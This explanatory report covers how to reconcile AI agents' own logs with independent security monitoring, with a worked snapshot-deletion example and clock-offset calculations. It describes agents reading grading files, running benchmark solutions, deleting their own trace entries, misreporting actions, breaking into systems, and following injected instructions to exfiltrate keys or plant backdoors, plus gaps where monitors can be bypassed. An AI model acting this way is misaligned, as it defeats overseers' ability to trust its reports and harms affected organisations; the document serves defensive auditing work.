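# Reconciling agent-side and defender-side records of AI actions: timestamps, identities and independent observation

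## Two records of the same action

An organisation that lets AI agents work on its computers usually has two records of what they did. The software that runs the agents records the task each agent received, the actions it requested, who approved them and the results. The organisation's security monitoring separately records the programs that started, the files that changed, the connections that opened and the accounts that signed in. Reconciliation means comparing the two records event by event and explaining every difference, much as accountants check a firm's own ledger against the bank's statement.

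### Agents, tool calls and runs

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by acting on the world, and an AI model chooses its actions. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on text to produce text. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also describes these systems as handling loosely specified objectives and running without continuous human intervention. Some create other agents to do parts of the work.

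A language model produces only text, so it cannot delete a file by itself. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a control loop connects the model to a framework that executes tools. The loop sends the model its task, and the model replies with a tool call, which is a request to run a command or use a service. The framework carries out the request, and the loop passes the result back to the model, which then makes another tool call or finishes. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to end.

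The agent-side record is everything the agent platform logs about its own agents. Most of it consists of transcripts, which are the logs of individual runs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. The rest is largely approvals, which are recorded decisions by a person or a reviewing system to allow a stated action. Either the company that supplies the platform or the in-house team that operates it may hold the agent-side record.

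The defender-side record comes from security monitoring outside the agent platform. An endpoint sensor, software installed on a machine, records processes, file access and connections. A cloud provider keeps an audit log of the requests made to its services and the accounts that made them. Network equipment and sign-in systems also keep logs. A security team collects these records for every user and program in the organisation, and most of them are unrelated to agents.

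### Why compare them

A transcript is the agent system's own account of its actions. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its run by telling the customer the flight is booked. Even if the transcript is intact, someone has to check the airline's database to find out whether the reservation exists.

Monitoring from outside has the opposite weakness, because it captures effects but rarely purposes. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a detection system for agents at Uber, notes that endpoint tools record an agent writing a file but miss the user's prompt, the agent's reasoning and the tool call behind the write. In one of its examples, a user asks for a summary of a support ticket, and the agent reads the machine's SSH keys (files that let their holder log in to other computers) and then makes a web request. A sensor can log the file read and the connection.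 They are alarming because the user had asked for a summary, and that request is in the transcript, not the sensor's log.

Sometimes each record looks harmless alone. Zheng and colleagues imagine an agent that, while tidying up program code, picks up a malicious instruction from a web page and inserts a backdoor. The agent platform logs a successful call to execute a script, while the system monitor logs a command shell writing to a file. An investigator needs both records, and needs to know that they describe the same action, before asking what the script wrote.

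The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports and system logs against each other, and detecting gaps between agents' stated intentions and their observed behaviour. They warn that tools do much of an agent's work and may operate outside the boundary that the agent system monitors. An organisation relying on agent-side records alone would then miss some of the actions it most wants to know about.

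In an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), defender-side monitoring raised the alert, but the team had to examine the agent's own activity to explain it. On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, the team running the test was reviewing the agent's activity. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* (Goli, 2026) reports that the agent had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, inventing identities to win over a human maintainer, and that the team contained the incident within an hour.

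AISI was well placed because it ran both the agent and the monitoring. Often two organisations are involved. Goli describes an OpenAI agent that got into non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026. Services Australia, the agency concerned, received notice twelve weeks later, on 10 September. The evidence was also in two places after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives the victim's reconstruction of the attack. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents from OpenAI's premises.

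An organisation that reconciles two records wants to answer the three questions that *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) puts at the centre of any audit: what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. The paper also distinguishes recording an action from recording enough detail to reconstruct it. For example, a log may show that an agent called a database but omit both the query and the data that came back. Even if two records both show a database call, an auditor may be unable to tell whether they describe the same call.

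### Four results of a comparison

Comparing the agent-side and defender-side records can give four results for any single event: the records agree, only the agent side has the event, only the defender side has it, or both have it but disagree about some detail. An event is unmatched if it appears in one record and nobody has found a counterpart in the other. None of the four results is enough on its own to show whether anything went wrong.

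The two records usually agree, which mostly means that the agent did what its platform logged. Agreement does not show that the action was legitimate. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a procurement agent with broad access to a firm's finances. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the actions ran under a trusted identity, and the two records could match on every payment.

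An event that appears only in the agent-side records may be a call that failed before it reached the service, or one that reached a service the security team does not monitor. The monitoring may also have lost the entry. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, ran a test system with ordinary logging software on its default settings, then stopped and restarted the relays that forward the logs. Access-log lines written while their relay was down never arrived, although no adversary was involved. More worryingly, the agent or its tool may have reported something that never took place, or somebody may have removed the defender's copy. In another of the directorate's scenarios, an insider asks a patching agent to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent, which has permission to do both, complies.

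Events that appear only in the defender's records often have an ordinary cause, such as another program using the same account or the agent running a script that its platform logged as one call, although the machine carried out many actions. This kind of logging can hide most of a run. When Theodoro gave an agent a tool for running batches of operations, the agent put about 86 per cent of its 1,283 actions through that tool, and the logs kept one entry per batch. More seriously, a thief may be using the agent's credentials outside the platform, or the agent may have found a route that the platform does not log or erased its own entries. Theodoro cites research in which agents deleted events from their own traces when asked to, and also unprompted when deletion raised their reward.

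When both records include an event but disagree about it, they may differ on the time, the target, the outcome or the identity of the actor. Clocks drift, and a service may report success after accepting a request but before carrying it out. The agent's account may also be false. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports searching one region when it verifiably searched another. The paper's design catches this with a script that runs after each session and checks the agent's own list of steps against logs that independent interceptors record and the agent can read but not modify. The script compares tool names and inputs and produces a fidelity score between 0 and 1.

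The same paper treats unmatched entries as signs of hidden or fabricated actions, which is reasonable if the interceptors lose no records. But ordinary logging lost records easily in Theodoro's test, so this rule would be harsh for most organisations, and an unmatched event is better treated as something to explain.

### An invented example

Suppose a company has a maintenance agent that deletes old snapshots, which are copies of a disk saved at a particular moment. The agent uses a cloud account named svc-ops and holds a token, a credential the cloud accepts as proof that the caller may use the account. A nightly backup job uses the same account. In one run, the agent makes three approved tool calls, and the agent platform timestamps them with its own clock. The cloud audit log, which uses a different clock, shows four deletions by svc-ops. An administrator also revokes (withdraws) the agent's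 token.

| Event | Clock | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Agent platform | 10:00:05.0 | Delete snapshot S1 |
| A2 | Agent platform | 10:00:20.0 to 10:00:34.0 | Run the script cleanup.sh |
| A3 | Agent platform | 10:00:40.0 | Delete snapshot S4; reported successful |
| D1 | Cloud | 10:00:07.7 | svc-ops deletes S1 |
| D2 | Cloud | 10:00:24.0 | svc-ops deletes S2 |
| D3 | Cloud | 10:00:30.0 | svc-ops deletes S3 |
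| Revocation | Cloud | 10:01:00.0 | Administrator revokes the agent's token |
| D4 | Cloud | 10:01:30.0 | svc-ops deletes S5 |

Both records include the deletion of S1, with timestamps 2.7 seconds apart. The gap could come from a difference between the clocks and from the time the request took to reach the cloud and complete, but we don't know how much each contributes. Until we do, every other comparison of times across the two records is uncertain by a similar amount.

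If the two clocks agree, snapshots S2 and S3 were deleted during the fourteen seconds that cleanup.sh ran. The agent platform has only one entry for the whole script, which doesn't show whether the script deleted them. If it did, it is also unclear whether the approver knew which snapshots would be deleted or only the name of the file.

S4 is the reverse case, in which the agent platform recorded a successful snapshot deletion but the cloud audit log has no entry for it. If the snapshot still exists, the investigation has to explain where the report of success came from, and if it does not, why the deletion was not logged.

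S5 does not appear in any tool call. It was deleted thirty seconds after the revocation, and both times here come from the same clock, so the order looks reliable. The backup job may have deleted it. If the agent did, the revocation either failed to stop it or took effect late. The agent and the backup job share a service account, so the account name does not show which of them was responsible. Goli warns that shared service accounts make attribution hard, and recommends giving each agent a unique identity with a named owner, an approval record and a mapping to the credentials it uses. The company in the example has the approvals but not the unique identity.

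### What investigators need from developers and deployers

Questions like these can be answered only if somebody kept the right material. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out three kinds of information that agent developers and deployers should have ready for incident investigators: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. For each kind, the paper separates what belongs in the incident report from what a company should share only on request, since full logs may contain personal data and system documents may contain trade secrets.

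The report would include redacted logs, the exact version of the model and system, the settings investigators need to re-run the incident, and a basic description of each tool. Ezell and colleagues would have companies store much more than this by default, including complete inputs and outputs for the model and surrounding components, with timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data and an identifier for the model or component concerned. They also want change logs for each new version, so that investigators can see whether a recent update introduced the fault.

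The list for tools is the most relevant to the snapshots. It includes the actions the agent attempted, the information the tool returned, any errors, how the agent gained access (for example, with the user's or the developer's credentials), and the tool's state before, during and after the interaction. A company that had recorded all this would know whether S4 existed at 10:00:39 and whether it existed a minute later.

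The retention period for these records has to balance investigators' needs against storage costs and privacy. Ezell and colleagues propose a default period that a company can extend if an investigation is needed, with longer storage where agents handle riskier work such as financial decisions. They cite as a model Anthropic's practice at the time of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers had agreements under which the developer stored nothing by default, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in those cases.

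The proposal is written for developers and deployers, so nearly all of it concerns the agent side. According to the proposal, activity logs will probably not be enough even there. For an agent that operates a web browser, the log consists of browser snapshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent agreed to a site's data collection policy in an earlier session.

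## What each side can see

In the invented example, the agent platform has one entry, A2, for the fourteen seconds that cleanup.sh ran. Other systems could each have recorded a different part of the same call. We assume for now that the script deleted snapshots S2 and S3 by running the cloud provider's command-line program once for each.

### One tool call in five layers

The agent software receives the model's request, checks that it has approval and starts the script. The operating system, which manages every program on the machine, starts the script's processes, opens their files and makes their connections. The script's requests cross the network to the cloud service, which checks the token and deletes the snapshots. An identity provider, which checks who is signing in and issues credentials, issued the token earlier.

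| Layer | Who writes the entry | What the entry could show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Agent platform | Tool, call identifier, command, approval, duration, success | What the script did |
| Operating system | Endpoint sensor | Each process, with its parent, account and command line; files opened; addresses contacted | The task and the approval |
| Network | Firewall, proxy or traffic monitor | Addresses, times, amount of data, sometimes the host name | The encrypted contents and the program responsible |
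| Cloud service | Cloud provider | svc-ops, the deletion, the snapshot, the time, the caller's address | Which program used the account, and why |
| Identity provider | Sign-in service | Who obtained the token, when and how | What the holder did with it |

No row has both the approval and the names of the deleted snapshots. To connect them, an investigator has to go through the layers in between, matching the fields that neighbouring layers share. The agent software and the sensor both have the command. The sensor and the cloud service both have a time and a network address, and the cloud service and the identity provider both have the account.

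Any of these links can break. A whole office may reach the internet through one address, in which case the cloud's entry identifies the office but not the machine. An identity provider usually logs when it issues a token but not when someone uses it, so a token issued in the morning may authorize deletions all day without another sign-in. Any layer may also hold less than the table shows, because most logging software has settings that control what it keeps.

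### What agent software logs by default

Claude Code, a coding agent, is an example of how much depends on those settings, which Anthropic documents field by field. It can export events to a collector the organisation chooses through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software logs and measurements. When a tool finishes, the exported event includes the tool's name, an identifier for the call, its duration, whether it succeeded, and the size of the input and the result. The event includes the command itself only if somebody has switched on an extra setting. With the defaults, the export for a call like A2 would show that the agent used its command shell successfully for fourteen seconds, but it would not mention cleanup.sh.

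Even with the extra setting, the field for a tool's arguments truncates any value longer than 512 characters, so a long database query might be incomplete. Recording prompts and the model's replies requires separate settings. The transcript holds more, but Anthropic treats its format as internal and warns that any release may change it. A company that relies on transcript fields to reconcile records may therefore have to fix its process after an update.

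Exported events also don't name the machine the session ran on, although an administrator can add a label by hand. Without the label, an investigator can't tell from the events which machine's endpoint sensor entries to look up. A rejected call produces an event for the decision but none for the result, so a search of results alone will miss it.

A settings file inside a code repository can switch off the export unless the administrator has fixed the setting centrally. Before version 2.1.217, a developer could also redirect part of the export away from the company's collector, even if the company had fixed the destination.

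Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, exports a similar series of events. Those listed in *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) include the user's prompt, the request to the model, the decision about a tool and the tool's result. Every event carries a session identifier, the model's name and the user's OpenAI account. Vaughan's list of shared fields does not include a machine name either.

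OpenTelemetry's contributors have been trying to agree on field names that would work for every product. Their *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span (a timed record of one operation) for tool execution. The span should include the tool's name and, if available, the call's identifier. The call's arguments and results are optional because they may contain sensitive information.

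OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are unfinished. The project's list of field names, *Gen AI*, now marks the current names as moved to a separate repository. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, Wang (2026) dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the conventions still had "Development" status in August, with no official release. Before the move, the project had asked makers of existing software to keep their older version of the conventions as the default. Two agents in one company may therefore both use OpenTelemetry but have different names for the same field. The identifier of a call is tool_use_id in Claude Code's events and gen_ai.tool.call.id in the conventions, so someone has to map one name to the other before a single search can cover both.

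### What one line of a transcript can hide

The smallest unit in a transcript is usually the tool call. An operating system handles system calls, which are requests from programs to do things such as open a file, start another program or connect to an address. One tool call can trigger hundreds of system calls.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) examines the transcripts and system-call logs of the same runs. In one task, an agent had to find the invented entries in a bibliography. It wrote a short piece of code to look up seven titles in Crossref, an index of academic publications. The transcript shows this as one action, while the system-call log shows 35 connections to Crossref. Later the agent ran a script meant to search Google Scholar, and the transcript shows the command and an error message. The system-call log supports the transcript, since it shows that the script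 opened its own file and contacted no host.

The difference matters more if the script is hostile. The researchers changed the instructions for the same task to tell the agent to run a script called sync_cache.sh. The script uploads the user's private SSH keys to an outside server and then performs the check the user expected. The transcript records this as one successful call. The system calls show a program opening the private key and then connecting to the server.

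AgentSpy runs each agent in a fresh virtual machine, where Linux's audit system logs the system calls made by the agent and all its descendant processes. A traffic monitor matches network addresses to host names. Recording starts after the task's software is set up and stops before results are collected, so neither step appears in the agent's record. Each entry gives the time, the process, the system call, its outcome, and the file, program or host involved.

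The researchers kept the log manageable by leaving out frequent calls that do not name a file, program or host. An investigator can therefore see that a process opened a file, but not how much of it the process read.

The researchers compare runs by reducing each one to three lists: commands run, files opened and hosts contacted. They divide the count for each item r by the total for its list, which gives a proportion p(r). For one list, the similarity of runs a and b is the sum of the smaller proportions divided by the sum of the larger ones:

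sim(a, b) = Σ min(pₐ(r), p_b(r)) / Σ max(pₐ(r), p_b(r))

A run that contacts one host 10 times and another host twice has a similarity of 1 with a run that contacts the same hosts 20 and 4 times. Runs with nothing in common score 0. The overall similarity is the average over the three lists.

Bühler and colleagues tried this on 77 tasks with three models and three runs of each. In 92.2 per cent of comparisons, runs in a set from a single task were more similar to each other than runs in a set that included another task. The test was fairly easy because the other task was always the one whose instructions differed most.

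The comparison with ordinary testing is more interesting. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed every test. Two of the researchers read AgentSpy's reports on these and marked any in which the agent had done something unrelated to the task. They marked 16, or 18 per cent, and their independent judgements almost always agreed. Some combinations fell into more than one group:

- In eight, the agent used a network service that the task did not call for.
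- In five, it explored the machine.
- In six, or 7 per cent of the 88, it read the files that grade the task. All six involved one model, deepseek-v4-flash.

In two combinations, also with deepseek-v4-flash, the agent ran the benchmark's own solution instead of working out the answer. All of these runs passed their tests.

A combination counted if any of its three runs showed the behaviour, so the share of individual runs may be lower. The researchers also compared system calls with test results, not with transcripts. Anyone who read the transcripts would have seen some of this behaviour, but the researchers don't report how much of it the transcripts omitted.

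For the security test, they used one case from each of five attack categories: data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and backdoors. They ran each case five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it, 50 runs in all. Fixed rules raised an alert if, for example, a process opened a private key or connected to a host outside the permitted list. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the malicious instruction, and the rules caught 14 of these, with no false positives.

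The backdoor accounted for all four misses. Its script added a hostile address to a project's settings in Git, which tracks changes to code, so that a later upload could send the code to the attacker. No rule applied because the agent had changed a file it was allowed to change and had not yet contacted anyone.

AgentSpy tests an agent on a machine used for nothing else. On an employee's laptop, the same system calls could come from a person.

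### Telling an agent from a developer

Elastic, which makes search and security software, gave a coding agent to hundreds of its developers and then realised that it had no record of what the agent did. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* explains why the company's endpoint sensors were not enough. The agent works under the developer's account, inside programs the developer started, and downloads files, installs packages and edits settings much as the developer would. An analyst who finds a suspicious command in the sensor's log may be unable to tell whether a person typed it or the agent produced it, perhaps after reading a document an attacker had planted.

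Elastic used hooks, which are points where the agent software starts an outside program and passes it a description of what is happening. The agent was Cursor, which has hooks for shell commands, file reads, edits and several other events. Elastic wrote a script of about 280 lines that adds an entry to a log each time a hook fires. Each entry gives the time, user, machine, session and model, along with the tool, command or file path where there is one. Log-collection software already on the laptops sends the entries to a central store.

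In the first two months, the company collected more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one, which surprised its staff. An investigator with only a list of shell commands would have missed most of what these agents did.

An analyst can take a command recorded by the endpoint sensor and look in the hook log for an entry with the same machine, user, command and time. A match suggests that the agent ran it. The lack of a match is weaker evidence, because the developer may have typed the command, a script may have run it, or the hook may have failed.

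Elastic found that hooks can fail without showing an error. Cursor reads its hook settings only when it starts, so the deployment looked complete even though machines sent nothing until users restarted the program. A space in the script's file path also stopped it from running, without an error. If the script crashes before it responds, Cursor allows the action by default. Elastic accepted this because it would rather lose a log line than block an engineer. Developers with administrator rights can remove the hooks and, on a Mac, edit the log file before the collector sends it. The company therefore considers it suspicious in itself when an active machine stops sending hook events.

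The script does not keep prompts, file contents or model replies. Elastic chose this to reassure its engineers that nobody was reading their code or conversations. As a result, the hook log can show that a command came from the agent but not what task it was for.

### Linking model messages to system calls

AgentSight, built by Zheng and colleagues, records an agent's task together with the effects of its actions, from outside the agent's code. It uses eBPF, a feature that lets small, checked programs run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. One program reads the agent's messages to and from the model inside the encryption library, where they are in plain text. Another records process starts, file opens and connections.

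AgentSight then looks for three clues that a system call came from a particular model reply:

- Process ancestry: the call comes from the agent or from a process that the agent started, directly or through other processes.
- Time: the call follows the reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Matching text: a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the call.

In the snapshot example, all three clues would probably connect the model's reply to the start of cleanup.sh. The deletion of S3 came several seconds later, outside the time window, and the reply may never have mentioned S3. Only ancestry would then connect the reply to the deletion, and that link would fail if the script had passed the job to a service that was already running. Zheng and colleagues describe the linking as heuristic, which seems more accurate than their claim that the clues together definitively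 establish cause and effect.

AgentSight was tested on an agent that was building a program from published code. A file in the code sent the agent to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent followed them, reading the machine's list of accounts and sending it to a server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. A second language model read the merged log and gave it a high score as a likely attack. This single case study gives no rate of missed attacks or false alarms.

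Zheng and colleagues measured how much monitoring slows Claude Code by timing it on three jobs, each run three times with monitoring and three times without. Monitoring added 3.4 per cent to the time for reading through a code repository, 4.9 per cent for writing code and 0.4 per cent for compiling, an average of 2.9 per cent. The slowdown appears small, but three runs are too few to measure it precisely. Bühler and colleagues repeated tasks ten times and found that the standard deviation of the running time was between 7 and 85 per cent of the median. They found no significant slowdown from AgentSpy, but acknowledge that their test could have detected only a large one.

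Claude Code offers another way to make the link, but only for programs that support it. If an administrator switches on tracing, which is off by default, Claude Code gives every shell command an identifier for the tool call that started it. A program that reads the identifier can add its own log entries to the same trace. A program that wasn't written to use the identifier, or that an attacker wrote, will leave no such entries.

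### Whether effects are enough

Outside monitoring rarely captures why an agent acted, and Zheng and colleagues argue that a log of system calls is therefore meaningless on its own. Bühler and colleagues reply, in effect, that some actions are forbidden whatever their purpose. If an agent must never open a private key, one logged system call that opens it is enough to prove a violation.

Their results support that reply for four of the five attacks. It fails for the backdoor, because adding an address to a project's Git settings is normal in some tasks and harmful in others. The lack of false alarms is also partly due to the setting, in which the researchers had defined a workspace for the agent and listed the hosts it could contact. Elastic found that agents on its developers' laptops constantly read .env files, which hold connection settings and often passwords, because ordinary work requires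 them. A rule against all such reads would produce constant alerts, so the company recommends learning each machine's usual level and investigating sharp rises.

Judging purpose from effects can also make innocent behaviour look bad. Bühler and colleagues marked the bibliography task as one of the combinations with unrelated activity because the agent searched DuckDuckGo in one run. In the transcript, the agent falls back on a web search after Crossref returns only approximate matches, which is a sensible way to check a citation. The researchers read the transcript whenever they could not tell what a run was for.

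In other cases, an action's effect matters whatever its purpose. Bühler and colleagues cite an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent already had the correct data on its machine but uploaded it to a public website without permission. It did this to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. In a network log, the upload would look like data theft. The agent's purpose appears more innocent in the transcript, but the data had still left the machine.

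For reconciliation, the reply is mostly right. The defender-side record has to establish whether somebody deleted S2, when, and from which account or process, and none of that requires knowing the motive. The transcript is usually the best available evidence of whether the deletion was part of the task, though it may be false or incomplete. Some model providers return the model's reasoning only in encrypted form, so the customer can see the actions but no stated reasons for them.

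### Putting both records into one format

Security teams often convert their logs into a common format so that one search covers all of them. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is an open standard for this, with agreed fields for events such as process starts and requests to online services. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports that version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added a profile for AI operations, which is a set of extra fields that can be added to existing event types.

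The new profile is short, with one object for the model and another for the context of a message in the copy of the standard that the software company Tenzir publishes. The context object can label a participant as a user, an assistant, a tool, an agent or an orchestrator, which coordinates other agents. In the development version of 1.9.0, which the schema site lmodel has a copy of, the profile can be added to process events and to requests to online services. A sensor's entry for the start of cleanup.sh could then include the name of the model responsible, if the sensor had a way to identify it.

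OCSF already had an "Agent" object, which refers to software such as endpoint sensors and backup tools. Someone searching for AI agent activity may therefore find the security team's own monitoring.

A common format can also hide where an entry came from. OWASP, a software security foundation, gives an example in which an AI agent's tool call becomes an OCSF event for a request to an online service, with the agent in the user field. Elastic has its own format, and its preview documentation puts Claude Code's tool results in the category "process". An agent's report that it ran a command may then appear beside a sensor's observation of the same command, in the same category and with similar fields. An analyst could count one action twice or, worse, mistake a second copy of the agent's report for independent confirmation. Every entry therefore needs to keep the name of the software that first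 wrote it.

AWS reports that the maintainers of OCSF and OpenTelemetry have begun working together to join security logs with operational ones. That would make the two sides' records easier to compare, but no more independent.

### Degrees of independence

Agreement between two records is stronger evidence when they have fewer dependencies in common. If one fault or one person could change both records in the same way, a match proves little. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and an organisation can assess it by checking what both records depend on.

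The host is the machine that holds the record, and a program with administrator rights there can access any log still on it. The administrator is whoever can switch off the recording or delete entries. Credentials matter if the agent's account can affect the other record. For example, if svc-ops can change the cloud's logging settings, the cloud audit log is less independent than it looks. The log pipeline is the chain of programs that carries entries to storage. If both records depend on one relay, an outage like the one in Theodoro's test could remove the same minutes from both, and comparing them would show no difference. The last item is the clock.

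The table applies these to three records that an organisation might compare with the agent platform's log, for an agent that runs on a developer's laptop and uses a cloud service.

| Record | Host | Administrator | Credentials | Log pipeline | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic's hook log | Shared | Shared if the developer has administrator rights | Shared | Separate | Shared |
| Endpoint sensor | Shared | Usually separate | Usually separate | Usually separate | Shared |
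| Cloud audit log | Separate | Depends on who runs the cloud account | Depends on the agent's permissions | Usually separate | Separate |

The hook log is weaker than its row suggests, because all its information comes from the agent software. Cursor controls when a hook fires and what the script receives. If Cursor does not fire a hook for an action, Elastic's script cannot record it. Although the security team collects this log, it belongs on the agent side of the comparison.

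System-call monitoring doesn't have that problem, though its designers can overstate its independence. Bühler and colleagues call AgentSpy's evidence independent of the agent, and it doesn't rely on anything the agent reports. However, the monitoring runs in the same virtual machine as the agent, and AgentSpy copies the logs out only after the run, so an agent that gained administrator rights inside the machine could alter them first. Zheng and colleagues describe the points that AgentSight watches as tamper-proof, but an administrator of the machine could stop the program that collects the events. Sending entries to another machine as they occur would leave less time for anyone to change them.

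A sensor and an agent on the same laptop read the same clock, so their entries line up without correction. But if that clock is an hour slow, both records are wrong by an hour, and comparing them won't reveal the error. The cloud audit log would show the discrepancy, because the cloud service keeps its own time.

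## Aligning the timestamps

In the invented example, the deletion of snapshot S1 is timestamped 10:00:05.0 in the agent-side record and 10:00:07.7 in the cloud audit log. This 2.7-second gap can occur without anyone having falsified either entry. Before matching the remaining entries by time, an analyst has to work out how much of the gap comes from a difference between the clocks.

### Why honest timestamps differ

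The clock offset is the difference between two clocks' readings at the same moment. In this example, it is positive if the cloud's clock is ahead of the agent platform's. The offset rarely stays constant, because two clocks never run at exactly the same rate. Lamport (1978) points out in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* that they will keep drifting apart unless something corrects them.

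Rounding adds a smaller error. If the cloud log kept only whole seconds, it would record the deletion of S1 at 10:00:07 or 10:00:08, depending on whether the software drops the fraction or rounds to the nearest second. Two events within the same second could also get the same timestamp, so the times would not show which came first. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security requirements from the US standards agency, warns about this loss of order.

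Time zones cause much larger errors, usually a whole number of hours. These are easy to notice unless the agent does the same job every hour, because each run may then line up with the wrong entries. A local time is also ambiguous if the entry doesn't give its offset from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the international time standard. For example, where clocks go back in autumn, one hour of local times occurs twice.

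The two sides may also record different moments of the same action. In the example, the agent platform timestamps a call when it sends the request, whereas Anthropic's agent software logs a tool's result when the tool finishes. If the platform also logged calls only when they finished, its only timestamp for cleanup.sh would be 10:00:34.0, later than both deletions the script may have made. An analyst might then rule out the script because its entry came after the deletions. If the entry includes the call's duration, as Claude Code's does, the analyst can subtract it from the timestamp to get the start time.

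In CloudTrail, the audit log of Amazon's cloud platform AWS, the event time is also when the service completed the request, according to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*. It is in UTC and comes from the machine that handled the request, so one log can contain times from many clocks. AWS generally synchronises these clocks, and the differences should be small, but an offset measured with one service is only approximately right for another.

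### Entries that arrive late

An entry's timestamp doesn't show when investigators could first search the entry. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average delivery time of about five minutes after a request, but AWS doesn't guarantee this. Until March 2023 the usual figure was 15 minutes, according to Tracebit, a security company that relies on these logs. If the customer's storage is unreachable, for example because it is misconfigured, CloudTrail keeps trying to deliver the files for 30 days.

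If the company in the example used CloudTrail and compared its records at 10:02, it might find no deletions in the cloud log, and all three of the agent's calls would look like false reports. By 10:10 most of the entries would probably have arrived. A comparison therefore needs to wait longer than the usual delay, and to run again later for any records still unmatched. It also helps to record the time of each search, so that a later reader knows what the analyst could have seen.

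Late entries may be out of order too. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* says that the events in a log file are in no particular order, so the analyst has to sort them by event time instead of by position in the file or time of arrival. CloudTrail can attach a note to an event it delivered late or corrected, giving the reason. Such a note on a late entry gives the analyst an ordinary explanation for why an earlier search missed it.

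### Calculating the offset

A single request and its reply can bound the offset. Suppose the agent platform sends a request at t1 and receives the reply at t2, both measured on its own clock. In between, the cloud service carries out the request and timestamps it ts on the cloud's clock.

Let u be the reading of the agent platform's clock at the moment of stamping. Nobody recorded u, but it must lie between t1 and t2, because the service could not act before the platform sent the request or reply before it had acted. The offset is ts − u. It is smallest if the stamping happened just as the reply arrived (u = t2) and largest if it happened just as the request left (u = t1). Therefore:

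ts − t2 ≤ offset ≤ ts − t1

For A1, the request left at 10:00:05.0 and the reply arrived at 10:00:05.6. The cloud stamped the deletion 10:00:07.7. The cloud's clock is therefore ahead by at least 7.7 − 5.6 = 2.1 seconds and at most 7.7 − 5.0 = 2.7 seconds, or 2.4 ± 0.3 seconds. This offset accounts for most of the original gap.

The 0.3 is half the time between request and reply. It is a firm limit rather than a statistical margin, and the true offset can be anywhere within it. The middle value would be exact if the stamping happened halfway through the exchange. If the request was slow to reach the cloud and the reply came back quickly, the offset is closer to 2.1.

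To convert a time from the agent platform's clock to the cloud's, the analyst adds the offset. cleanup.sh ran from 10:00:20.0 to 10:00:34.0 on the agent platform's clock, or 10:00:22.4 to 10:00:36.4 on the cloud's, with an uncertainty of 0.3 seconds at each end. D2, the deletion of S2, happened at 10:00:24.0, and D3, the deletion of S3, at 10:00:30.0. Both fall inside even the shortest possible interval, from 10:00:22.7 to 10:00:36.1.

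Time alone therefore cannot separate D2 from D3. The backup job could have made either or both deletions while the script was running, and only evidence about which program made each request can show whether it did.

The calculation depends on A1 and D1 referring to the same action. Here the pairing is safe because S1 is a single snapshot, which can be deleted only once. For a repeatable action, such as reading a file, it is better to match records by an identifier. AWS services generate an identifier for each request and return it in the response, and AWS notes that customers can use it to match a log event to the request. An agent platform that had saved the response could make this match without comparing timestamps.

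The service must also stamp the action before the reply arrives. Some services reply as soon as they accept a request and carry it out later. If the cloud stamped D1 when the deletion finished, two seconds after the reply, the calculation would overestimate the offset, whose true value would be below 2.1. An analyst can check for this by comparing slow operations with quick ones, since the stamp on a quick operation can't be as late.

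Rounding also widens the limits. If the cloud log had dropped the fraction and shown D1 at 10:00:07, the true time could have been from 10:00:07.0 up to 10:00:08.0. The offset would then lie between 1.4 and 3.0 seconds, a range of 1.6 seconds instead of 0.6.

More pairs can narrow the range. Suppose another request ten minutes later put the offset between 2.5 and 2.9 seconds. If the clocks had barely drifted in that time, the offset would have to fall within both ranges, leaving about 2.5 to 2.7 seconds. Pairs with the quickest replies are the most useful.

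The Network Time Protocol (NTP), which most computers use to set their clocks, does a similar calculation with one more timestamp. Mills (2010), in *NTPv4 Specification*, has the server record both when a request arrives, r, and when the reply leaves, s. In the notation used here:

offset = ½ [(r − t1) + (s − t2)]

delay = (t2 − t1) − (s − r)

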